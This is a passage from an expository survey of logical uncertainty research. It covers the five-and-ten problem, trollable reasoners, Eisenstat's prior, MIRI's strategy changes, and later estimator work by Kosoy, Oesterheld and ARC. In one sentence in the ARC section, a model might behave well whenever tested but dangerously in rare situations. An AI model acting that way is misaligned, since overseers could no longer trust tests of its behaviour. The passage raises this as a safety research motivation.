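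The *five-and-ten problem* shows how badly the first gap can mislead an agent. In this problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would bring more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that S is provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.
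2. The first half of S is then true. The second half is true as well, because logic counts an "if" sentence as true when its condition is false.
3. So if S is provable, S is true, and one can prove this by the reasoning above.
4. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that whenever one can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", one can prove S itself.
5. S is therefore provable, and the agent takes the $5.

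Nothing in the proof is mistaken, and giving the agent more time to think doesn't help.

Demski and Garrabrant also explain why it isn't enough for a reasoner to start with computable probabilities and update them on each new theorem by Bayes' rule. No computable probabilities are consistent with all the consequences of arithmetic, so the reasoner starts with no correct hypothesis to settle on. As it learns more mathematical truths, its beliefs can swing back and forth instead of approaching sensible values.

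### Misleading a mathematician with true theorems

Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) had shown how bad these swings could be. The paper's troll never lies, but chooses which theorems to show a reasoner and in what order.

The simplest version of the result, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, makes few assumptions. A program computes the reasoner's probabilities, which obey the axioms wherever a truth table can settle the matter and give no theorem probability 0. For any sentence A with probability strictly between 0 and 1, the troll finds a theorem B for which P(B|A), the reasoner's probability for B given A, is at most 1/2. The troll then shows the reasoner a proof of "if A then B", which is a theorem because B is one, without mentioning that B is provable by itself.

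"A and (if A then B)" means the same as "A and B", while "not A and (if A then B)" means the same as "not A". Conditioning on "if A then B" therefore changes the odds on A from P(A)/P(not A) to

P(A and B)/P(not A) = P(B|A) × P(A)/P(not A),

which is at most half of what they were. Ten such theorems can reduce even odds to 1 to 1,024. To push A back up, the troll uses theorems that the reasoner would doubt if A were false.

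The troll can always find a suitable B by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let G be the sentence "the reasoner's value for P(G|A) is not above 1/2". Suppose for simplicity that the program computes this value exactly. The calculation is finite, so arithmetic proves or refutes G. If the value is 1/2 or less, G is a theorem and can serve as B. If the value is more than 1/2, "not G" is a theorem to which the reasoner gives a probability of less than 1/2, so it can serve as B. After each update, the troll can construct a new sentence about the reasoner's new probabilities.

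Demski gives a more familiar example of the first half of the trick. The axiom of choice, which is about selecting one member from each of many sets, sounds harmless to most people. Then they learn that it implies the Banach-Tarski paradox, the result that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this hard to believe may reasonably become less confident in the axiom.

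The result matters even if one ignores sentences that arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove, because A might be a theorem that somebody will prove next year. Until then, a troll can make the reasoner almost certain that A is false. Demski worried less about hostile mathematicians than about reasoners misleading themselves by the order in which they happen to search for proofs.

Demski was reluctant to give up Bayesian updating because he thought a reasoner planning ahead would approve of it, while a reasoner that changed its beliefs in another way would have a motive to rewrite its own program. He had hoped to keep the method by conditioning on "A is provable" instead of on A, but the same paper shows that a troll can manipulate this reasoner too, for a wide range of sentences.

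A logical inductor's prices cannot swing forever, because a trader could then make unlimited profits by buying shares in a sentence whenever the price is low and selling them whenever it is high. Garrabrant and colleagues sketched this argument in the 2017 conference paper. The price of every sentence must therefore converge, in whatever order the theorems arrive, but this does not limit how far a troll could move a price along the way.

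### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

In January 2018 Demski described a Bayesian solution by Sam Eisenstat in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). During a discussion of the earlier result at MIRI, someone had remarked that the reasoner ignored how its information was selected. A person guessing the colors in a pit of plastic balls should draw one conclusion from balls picked at random and another from balls picked by someone who likes blue. Eisenstat's reasoner has beliefs about the order in which facts will arrive as well as about the facts themselves. The method works as follows:

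1. Draw random sentences as in Demski's 2012 process, but reject one only if truth tables show that it contradicts the earlier ones. Each sentence A has a positive weight μ(A), its chance of coming up on a single draw.
2. Treat the resulting sequence as the order in which nature will reveal true sentences. P(A) is the chance that A appears anywhere in it.
3. When the nth theorem arrives, condition on "the nth sentence in the sequence is this one".

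Eisenstat added steps 2 and 3, which defeat the troll. After seeing "if A then B" in fifth place, the reasoner still expects the sixth sentence to be a fresh draw. Unless the theorems so far have settled A, that draw could be A itself. P(A) is therefore at least μ(A) and, by the same reasoning, at most 1 − μ(not A). If A and "not A" each have a weight of 1%, the troll can never push P(A) below 1% or above 99%. Starting from even odds, halving the odds six times would bring P(A) down to about 1.5%, and a seventh halving is impossible because it would take P(A) below 1%.

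A program can also compute these probabilities to any accuracy in finite time, because it can calculate how many draws it needs before A or "not A" will almost certainly have appeared. With the 2012 process, by contrast, an undiscovered contradiction might always make the estimate wrong.

The beliefs also converge, even about a sentence A that no theorem ever decides. The proof takes a finite set of undecided sentences so large that the process will almost certainly draw A or "not A" before it draws any undecided sentence outside the set. The theorems can reveal only finitely many logical relations among these sentences, and once they have revealed them all, later theorems have almost no effect on A's probability. The final probabilities depend on which theorems arrive but not on their order. If every theorem of Peano arithmetic arrives eventually, the final probabilities are fully coherent.

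The protection is very uneven, however. In the comments on Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), a reader pointed out that the weights must add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level. For example, fewer than a hundred sentences can have a weight above 1%. A long conjecture might have a weight of 2^−100, and the troll could then move its probability almost anywhere despite the guarantee.

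The reasoner also can't learn that it is dealing with a troll, because it expects the next theorem to be an ordinary random draw however many one-sided theorems it has seen. Like a user of Garber's calculator, it must respect every truth table, so it cannot be unsure about even a tautology with a hundred sentence letters.

Eisenstat's method also loses a feature of the 2015 version of Demski's prior. That prior drew programs that print lists of sentences, and a reasoner could check some of a program's output and come to believe the rest. Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, explains why the method cannot simply add such programs. To compute P(A) within a known time, the reasoner must be nearly sure that A or "not A" will turn up by a certain draw. A program that prints an endless list of unrelated sentences could delay both forever.

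Appel proposed that the reasoner draw programs that check lists instead of printing them. The reasoner would drop any checker that took too long, rejected theorems already seen, or rejected both a sentence and its negation. It would come to trust the checkers that remained. But Appel soon noticed that a natural checker for logical consistency can eventually reject both a sentence and its negation. The reasoner would foresee this and become nearly certain that consistency, which had held so far, would one day fail.

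Demski still regarded logical induction as "the gold standard for logical uncertainty" after Eisenstat's result, though he hoped that simple random processes would gain more of its properties. Eisenstat's method shows that Bayesian updating need not cause the swings, since they depend on what the reasoner conditions on. But the method's guarantee is strong only for sentences that already have substantial weight, and those are seldom the ones a mathematician is working on.

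### Changing one's mind without Bayes' theorem

In a June 2020 talk, Demski drew a broader lesson from logical induction, that a rational change of belief does not have to follow Bayes' theorem. He wished everyone on LessWrong had drawn the same lesson. Jeffrey had reached a similar view decades earlier and called it *radical probabilism*.

The main argument for Bayesian updating is Lewis's betting scheme, which works only against people who know in advance how they will respond to what they learn. Demski argued that reasoners often don't know this. Someone about to spend an hour on a difficult proof doesn't know what they will believe afterwards, and neither does a program that hasn't finished its calculation. Demski held the view mainly because of logical uncertainty, and he was surprised that Jeffrey had arrived at it without considering the subject.

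This leaves a reasoner free to make almost any single change, but it rules out some series of changes. Suppose a coin is fair, but someone is sure that it lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time and gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, Bayes' theorem returns both probabilities to 1/2, and the next toss moves one to 2/3 and the other to 1/3. With a fair coin this happens infinitely often, so the beliefs never settle. A bettor can repeatedly buy a ticket that pays $1 if one hypothesis is true for 33 cents and sell it back later for 67 cents. A logical inductor would stop making such large swings, even if it had no hypothesis that explained the tosses.

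A strict Bayesian can reply that the person should have included the fair coin among the hypotheses. Demski answered that one can always invent another troublesome coin, such as one that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times. More importantly, an agent like Emmy can't include the whole truth among her hypotheses, because the world is too large to fit in her head. He granted that some prior might avoid the problem in general. His argument is a good one against treating Bayes' theorem as the only rational way to learn, but it doesn't provide a replacement, so the lack of transparency that Garrabrant and colleagues had admitted in 2017 remained. Demski accepted that one could see his account as merely explaining the older result, though he thought it pointed to "an important shift in perspective".

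### Why MIRI turned to other work

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described research that MIRI had begun in 2017, based on ideas by Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares himself. The researchers wrote software to test ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train modern AI systems, that would produce systems that were easier to understand and direct. Soares gave few technical details because MIRI had decided to keep most of its new results private by default. Ideas for making AI safe might also help people make it more powerful, and researchers said they thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this in advance.

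MIRI had already been cautious with logical induction. Board member Anna Salamon recalled that the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure the theory was not dangerous before releasing it, although it involved "no practical engineering at all".

Soares said that work on embedded agency continued alongside the new projects. In a fundraising appeal the same month, MIRI linked to Eisenstat's result and called its recent public results in this area "relatively small" compared with two papers its researchers were still writing. Because of the privacy policy, the public record after 2018 may understate how much work MIRI did on logical uncertainty.

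MIRI's attention may have shifted because the problem seemed solved well enough for its purposes. Soares wrote that "we're not fully out of the dark", and that logical inductors offered a clue about how probability works in mathematics but not a full answer. But he was excited that somebody had written down a theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier. If the purpose was to remove a basic confusion, the first working theory probably mattered more than later improvements to it.

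The difficulty of hiring for its older research seems to have mattered more to MIRI than the difficulty of using the results. MIRI could speed up that research only by finding mathematicians of an unusual kind, whereas it believed that good engineers could contribute to the new projects, and it had recently raised enough money to hire some. Soares agreed that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, but he said that they were not supposed to. He had never expected it to be directly useful, so its lack of applications is unlikely to have changed his mind.

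Soares also wrote that "haste is essential", because many people at MIRI were alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning. Concern about time became more prominent in MIRI's later statements. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares concluded that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", partly because it was moving too slowly given how soon powerful AI might arrive and how hard it would be to make that AI safe. He was unsure whether the fault lay with the researchers, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

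That verdict applied to the projects begun in 2017, not to logical induction or embedded agency. MIRI considered two new theories the most interesting part of its public work that year. *Infra-Bayesianism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory about reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Garrabrant's theory of *Cartesian frames* describes agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. His public research had thus moved from beliefs about mathematics to the nature of agents.

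In early 2024 MIRI gave policy and communication priority over research. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) divided the institute's recent history into a period focused on agent foundations, which began in 2013, and one focused on engineering-heavy research, from 2017 to 2020. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. In May, MIRI (2024) confirmed that technical governance research also ranked above alignment research.

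The shortage of time is therefore the best-documented explanation for why MIRI ended this research, though it comes from the people who made the decision. It explains the 2024 change better than the 2017 one, because in 2017 MIRI still expected theoretical research to pay off and mainly wanted it to go faster.

The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024. MIRI announced that the team's members would continue as independent researchers. Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had spent much of his research time that year taking part in the decision and then looking for jobs and grants. In August he was returning to research, although he had no funding yet. MIRI had already reported in its April newsletter that Soares had moved from chief executive to president. Appel joined ALTER-US, a project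 that supports mathematical research on AI safety. Its sister organization ALTER (2024) announced the appointment and noted that MIRI was moving away from such work.

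## Successor and rival approaches, 2016 to 2026

While MIRI turned to other work, researchers inside and outside it kept looking for a standard for beliefs about unproved statements. Most kept logical induction's restriction to fast computation, but they disagreed about what the standard should apply to. In logical induction, it applies to one series of prices over time, which must not let any fast trader profit forever. Rival standards applied to the average error over many similar questions, the rewards of acting on a belief, or the argument behind an estimate.

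### Average error over many questions

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts with a bet about a license plate. Someone sees the number 7614829 on a passing car and offers a friend 10-to-1 odds that it is composite. Neither can test it in their head. As in Yuan's example, ruling out small divisors (here 2, 3 and 5) raises the chance that the number is prime, from about 6% to about 22%. At these odds, a $1 bet that it is prime has an expected gain of about $1.40. The friend is right to accept the bet but loses it, because 7,614,829 = 271 × 28,099.

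The correct probability for this number was 0, so one cannot defend 22% by looking at this number alone. Kosoy instead judges the method that produced the figure. Let D_k be a probability distribution over questions of size k, and let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. In the simplest version, an algorithm P that runs in time polynomial in k is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every other such algorithm Q,

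E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

E is the average over questions drawn from D_k, and ε(k) is an error that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any higher power. If an algorithm cannot distinguish between the numbers in a group and 22% of them are prime, it minimizes its average squared error by answering 0.22 for all of them. That gives an error of about 0.17, compared with 0.22 for answering 0 and 0.25 for answering 0.5.

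The license plate example is only an illustration. Mathematicians have known a polynomial-time test for primes since 2002, so an optimal estimator would use it and answer 0 or 1. Kosoy's formal example uses *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Some yes-or-no facts about the input are so hard to recover from the output that no fast program can guess them noticeably better than chance. If such functions exist, as cryptographers assume, 1/2 is an optimal estimate for these facts.

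Kosoy proved that optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are well calibrated, their values add for mutually exclusive claims, and their values multiply for claims whose dependence no fast program can detect. Two optimal estimators for the same problem also agree closely on average, whereas two logical inductors can permanently assign different probabilities to a sentence that the axioms do not settle.

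One theorem covers problems for which a program can quickly generate random questions together with estimates of their answers that are right on average. The estimator generates many such examples, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the smallest total squared error.

For other problems, no optimal estimator exists. Suppose there is only one question of each size, such as whether the digit of pi at position Ack(n,n) is a 7. An estimator that always answers 0.1 has a squared error of 0.81 whenever the digit is a 7, while a program that always answers 1 has no error in those cases. That program has a much larger error at the other sizes, but the definition compares the two at each size separately, so 0.1 is not optimal. Only an estimator that gets nearly every digit right would qualify. Logical induction gives the natural answer of 0.1.

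Kosoy later helped develop infra-Bayesianism. Her work with a group called CoRAL has funding until about the end of 2027, according to ALTER (2026).

In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) adopted Kosoy's standard and argued that it makes no sense to judge a belief about a single question, because the best answer is the question's truth value, which a program could have stored in advance.

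MacFie also considered a market in which both sides have limited time, but in which all the trading happens at once. A seller posts a price f(x) for each question x, and a buyer chooses a quantity g(x), which is negative for a sale. If F(x) is what the ticket finally pays, the buyer's gain on all questions of length n is

Σ (F(x) − f(x)) g(x).

SAT asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to make it true. MacFie cites a theorem about SAT by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma. Unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, some polynomial-time buyer gains more than a fixed amount at infinitely many lengths when a polynomial-time program sets the prices. A seller therefore cannot expect to be safe from buyers who are just as fast. The logical induction algorithm avoids this by taking far more time than any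 of its traders.

### Choosing actions instead of setting prices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applied the market idea to actions. In one of its examples, an agent can take 60 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if the 10^100th binary digit of pi is a 1. As in Savage's example, the agent can follow standard decision theory only by computing the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory under which the agent should take the 60 cents if it cannot predict such digits better than chance.

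As in the five-and-ten problem, calculating the expected value of each option from a logical inductor's prices requires beliefs about what would happen if the agent did something it will not do. An agent that sometimes acts at random can test those beliefs, but Oesterheld and colleagues did not think rationality should require random choices.

In their theory, an agent faces one set of options after another. It chooses an option, states how much it expects to earn, and sees only the reward for what it chose, which lies between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

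1. In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations. The total reward from these tests must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

These conditions resolve a decision problem that leads a logically omniscient agent into contradiction. One option pays 50 cents. The other pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent that was going to take the 50 cents would know that the other option was worth $1 and would take that instead, which is a contradiction. For a boundedly rational inductive agent, a hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts 50 cents is always right about the payoff, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 50 cents. The first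 condition then requires it to earn that much on average. Since the second option never pays an agent that takes it, the agent must take the first nearly every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues built such an agent using an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n.

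Suppose the first hypothesis on the list promises 90 cents from a ticket on a distant binary digit of pi, with a new digit each round, and the second promises 60 cents from a safe option. Once the second has saved 60 cents, the first must bid more than that to win, but it receives only 50 cents on average, so it loses an average of at least 10 cents per win. Its allowances over the first million rounds add up to about $14.40, so it can win only about 144 of those rounds on average. The agent takes the safe 60 cents in nearly all the others.

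The agent must take slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers. If it were no slower, a hypothesis could simulate the agent, always recommend an option the agent was not going to choose, and promise the highest possible reward. The agent would never test this hypothesis and so could never have grounds to reject it.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that their agents learn to earn at least as much, on average, as any option that a fast program can show to be safe. The agents also learn to earn at least the average reward of an option whose individual rewards no fast program can predict. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents can also settle on other outcomes.

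As with logical induction, these guarantees hold only in the long run. They also do not make the agent's beliefs coherent, because an agent can choose well without having any opinion about how the probabilities of related sentences should fit together. Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether a stronger version of their criterion could ensure coherence.

### The presumption of independence

Christiano, whose 2014 report had looked for a weaker kind of consistency, took a different approach at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) pointed out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that a logical inductor learns to trust a type of argument only after seeing it make good predictions. They wanted an algorithm that could take an argument and immediately give an estimate reflecting it, just as a proof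 checker can accept a proof without a record of earlier successes.

Christiano and colleagues' basic rule is the *presumption of independence*. Someone who has probabilities for A and B but knows nothing about how the two are related should estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B), and revise the estimate if they find a connection. The researchers credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule in 2012.

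A random SAT formula shows how the rule works. Suppose the formula has 20 variables and 80 clauses. Each clause lists three different variables, some of them negated, and requires at least one of the three items to be true. It fails in only one of the eight ways of setting its variables, so 7/8 of all assignments satisfy it. There are 2^20, or about a million, assignments. If the clauses are independent, the number that satisfy all 80 is about

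2^20 × (7/8)^80 ≈ 24.

If someone then notices that two clauses are identical, the second rules out nothing new, so the estimate rises by a factor of 8/7 to 27.5. If two clauses instead use the same three variables with different negations, they rule out different assignments, leaving 6/8 of all assignments rather than 49/64, and the estimate falls to 23.6. Researchers already make such estimates for particular problems, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites work by Marc Mézard and Riccardo Zecchina on random formulas. ARC wanted one framework for a very large class of such arguments.

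The rule also gives an estimate for twin primes. If x and x + 2 are each prime independently with probability about 1/ln x, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Summing this over the numbers up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs. Accounting for known connections, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raises the estimate by about 30%, to roughly 8,250, compared with the actual number of 8,169. The estimate grows without limit as the range increases, so the argument gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1.

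This probability of 1 is not a sensible betting price. The same calculation also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, unless it accounts for the fact that one number in each pair is even. Christiano and colleagues explain that their probabilities measure uncertainty due to chance but not the possibility of an overlooked connection.

They give a less obvious example from Fermat's last theorem. The presumption of independence implies that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers, and that there should be about three with a and b up to a million, but there are none. Mathematicians found centuries ago that any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula. If no small solution exists, there are no solutions, and the probability falls from 1 to 0. Someone betting on the twin prime conjecture would have to allow for a discovery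 like this, but the method does not specify how large that allowance should be.

### Six properties that are hard to combine

A *heuristic estimator* is an algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments and returns an estimate of the expression's value. Christiano and colleagues wanted it to have six properties:

1. It estimates a constant correctly.
2. Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
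3. If it has a proof that X is at least 0, its estimate of X is at least 0, whatever other arguments it has.
4. An irrelevant argument makes no difference.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
6. If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

They could state the fourth and sixth only informally, and they knew of no estimator that had all six. It is especially difficult to extend the sixth property to cases in which some connections are known. Suppose an estimator gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the claims that a digit of pi is a 1, a 2 or a 3, and learns that no two of these can both be true. A natural method is to take account of the correlation between each pair and assume that there is no additional three-way correlation. The estimate that all three claims are true is then

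0.1³ + 3 × 0.1 × (0 − 0.1²) = −0.002,

which is impossible for a probability. Christiano and colleagues' own best attempt used this kind of calculation, and it often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

They did not require every valid argument to improve an estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and an estimator with no information estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses arguments to mislead the estimator can usually succeed, as Demski's troll could with theorems.

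*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without any calculations, the estimate is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the total to 90.5, a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 lowers it to 90, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the true value, 78. Before seeing any proof, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90 on average.

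An algorithm could satisfy this principle trivially by recognizing questions about its own estimates and giving the required answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered a test that does not depend on the estimator's opinion of itself. For a quantity Y drawn from some distribution, and another quantity X that might help predict it, they required the estimate f(Y) to satisfy

E[(Y − f(Y)) X] = 0.

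This means X must not help predict the estimator's errors. Kosoy had used nearly the same condition in 2016, but with the output of every fast program in place of X. Even a short list of predictors can make the condition hard to meet. Christiano and colleagues proved that, for one problem about products of normally distributed variables, computing an accurate estimator of a simple linear form is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT formula exactly.

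### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a narrower goal, which Neyman (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, describes as understanding the outputs of neural networks better than one can by running them on random inputs. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for every type of network and every level of precision, some method of analyzing the weights does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing, on average over networks with random weights.

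The method must be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not defined exactly. In the 2026 post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes the idea as never assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. The post uses the example of estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. If 530 of 1,000 checked numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 53%. A mechanistic estimator could presume that each number has a 50% chance and that different numbers are uncorrelated. The 30 cases above the expected 500 then change its estimate only for the numbers it has checked, so its overall estimate stays within 0.000003 percentage points of 50%.

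This estimator ignores the kind of evidence that the algorithms for the Benford test and logical induction learn from. ARC excludes that evidence because training might produce a model that behaves well whenever anyone tests it but dangerously in some rare situation. Good behavior on a sample would then be poor evidence of how the model behaves on other inputs.

The clearest success so far concerns simple networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives methods for estimating a network's average output by calculating how the means, correlations and higher-order correlations of its internal values change from layer to layer. With n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an average squared error of about ε². The best method in the paper takes time proportional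 to n/ε² when the required error is small enough. The proof covers networks built from polynomial functions. In experiments with a more common type of network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was in some cases more than 100 times as accurate or efficient as sampling.

Their calculation has the same basis as the one that produced a probability of −0.002. It works much better here because two units in a wide random network are usually only weakly correlated, so leaving out the more complicated correlations causes little error. Training creates structure in a network, and the estimator would need arguments describing that structure. According to ARC's post, the researchers do not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this kind, and "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC has also started a public contest to improve its methods for random networks.

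### Gödel's statement about pi

MacFie recalls that in 1951 Gödel considered the unproved claim that for every n, at least one digit of pi between the nth and the n²th is not a 0. Gödel thought the probability of this claim approached 1 as people verified it for larger and larger n. George Boolos later asked at which n the probability would pass 0.999.

The presumption of independence gives a quick answer for n ≥ 2. There are n² − n − 1 digits strictly between the nth and the n²th, so the chance that they are all 0 is 1 in 10^(n² − n − 1). This is 1 in 100,000 for n = 3 and 1 in 100 billion for n = 4. Someone who has checked only n = 2 can therefore give the claim a probability of about 0.99999.

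Someone who only counted successes would be much slower to reach this level of confidence. Under the formula from the needle example, (s + 1)/(n + 2), they would need 998 successes in a row to give even the next case a probability of 0.999. A logical inductor could learn to use the independence argument, but its definition doesn't specify how long that would take. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly criticizes the theory for giving no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task and no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do. Because logical inductors violate the Gaifman condition, their price for Gödel's claim will never approach $1 if the claim is true but unprovable.

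MacFie rejects Boolos's question in this form. There may be no proof or disproof to settle a bet on the claim, and if there is one, a program could store the answer. We can judge a general method for such questions, but the result depends on which family of questions we put the claim in. MacFie sees the same difficulty in the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's prediction that a paper around 2100 might announce that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability greater than 0.99999. Kosoy also doubts that such general claims have meaningful probabilities, since no one knows when, or whether, a bet on them would pay out. Oesterheld and colleagues deny that any theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture.

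Pettigrew's rule for logical learning applies only when someone rules out a possibility. The independence argument rules out none, so the rule gives no reason to change one's mind after hearing the argument. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) also starts from a list of possibilities that includes some impossible ones. It represents sentences as vectors and treats deduction as redistributing a fixed total of "plausibility". The number of dimensions grows so fast with the complexity of the sentences that the full calculation is impractical.

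The independence argument is the most useful of these approaches for someone who must decide today how much to believe Gödel's claim, because it gives a specific number and a reason for it. But before betting at odds of 100,000 to 1, that person should consider how often such arguments fail. Christiano and colleagues sampled from a list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than 75% of the conjectures. They cautioned that, without a formal definition of a valid argument, they could not assess how often someone could argue just as plausibly for a false claim.
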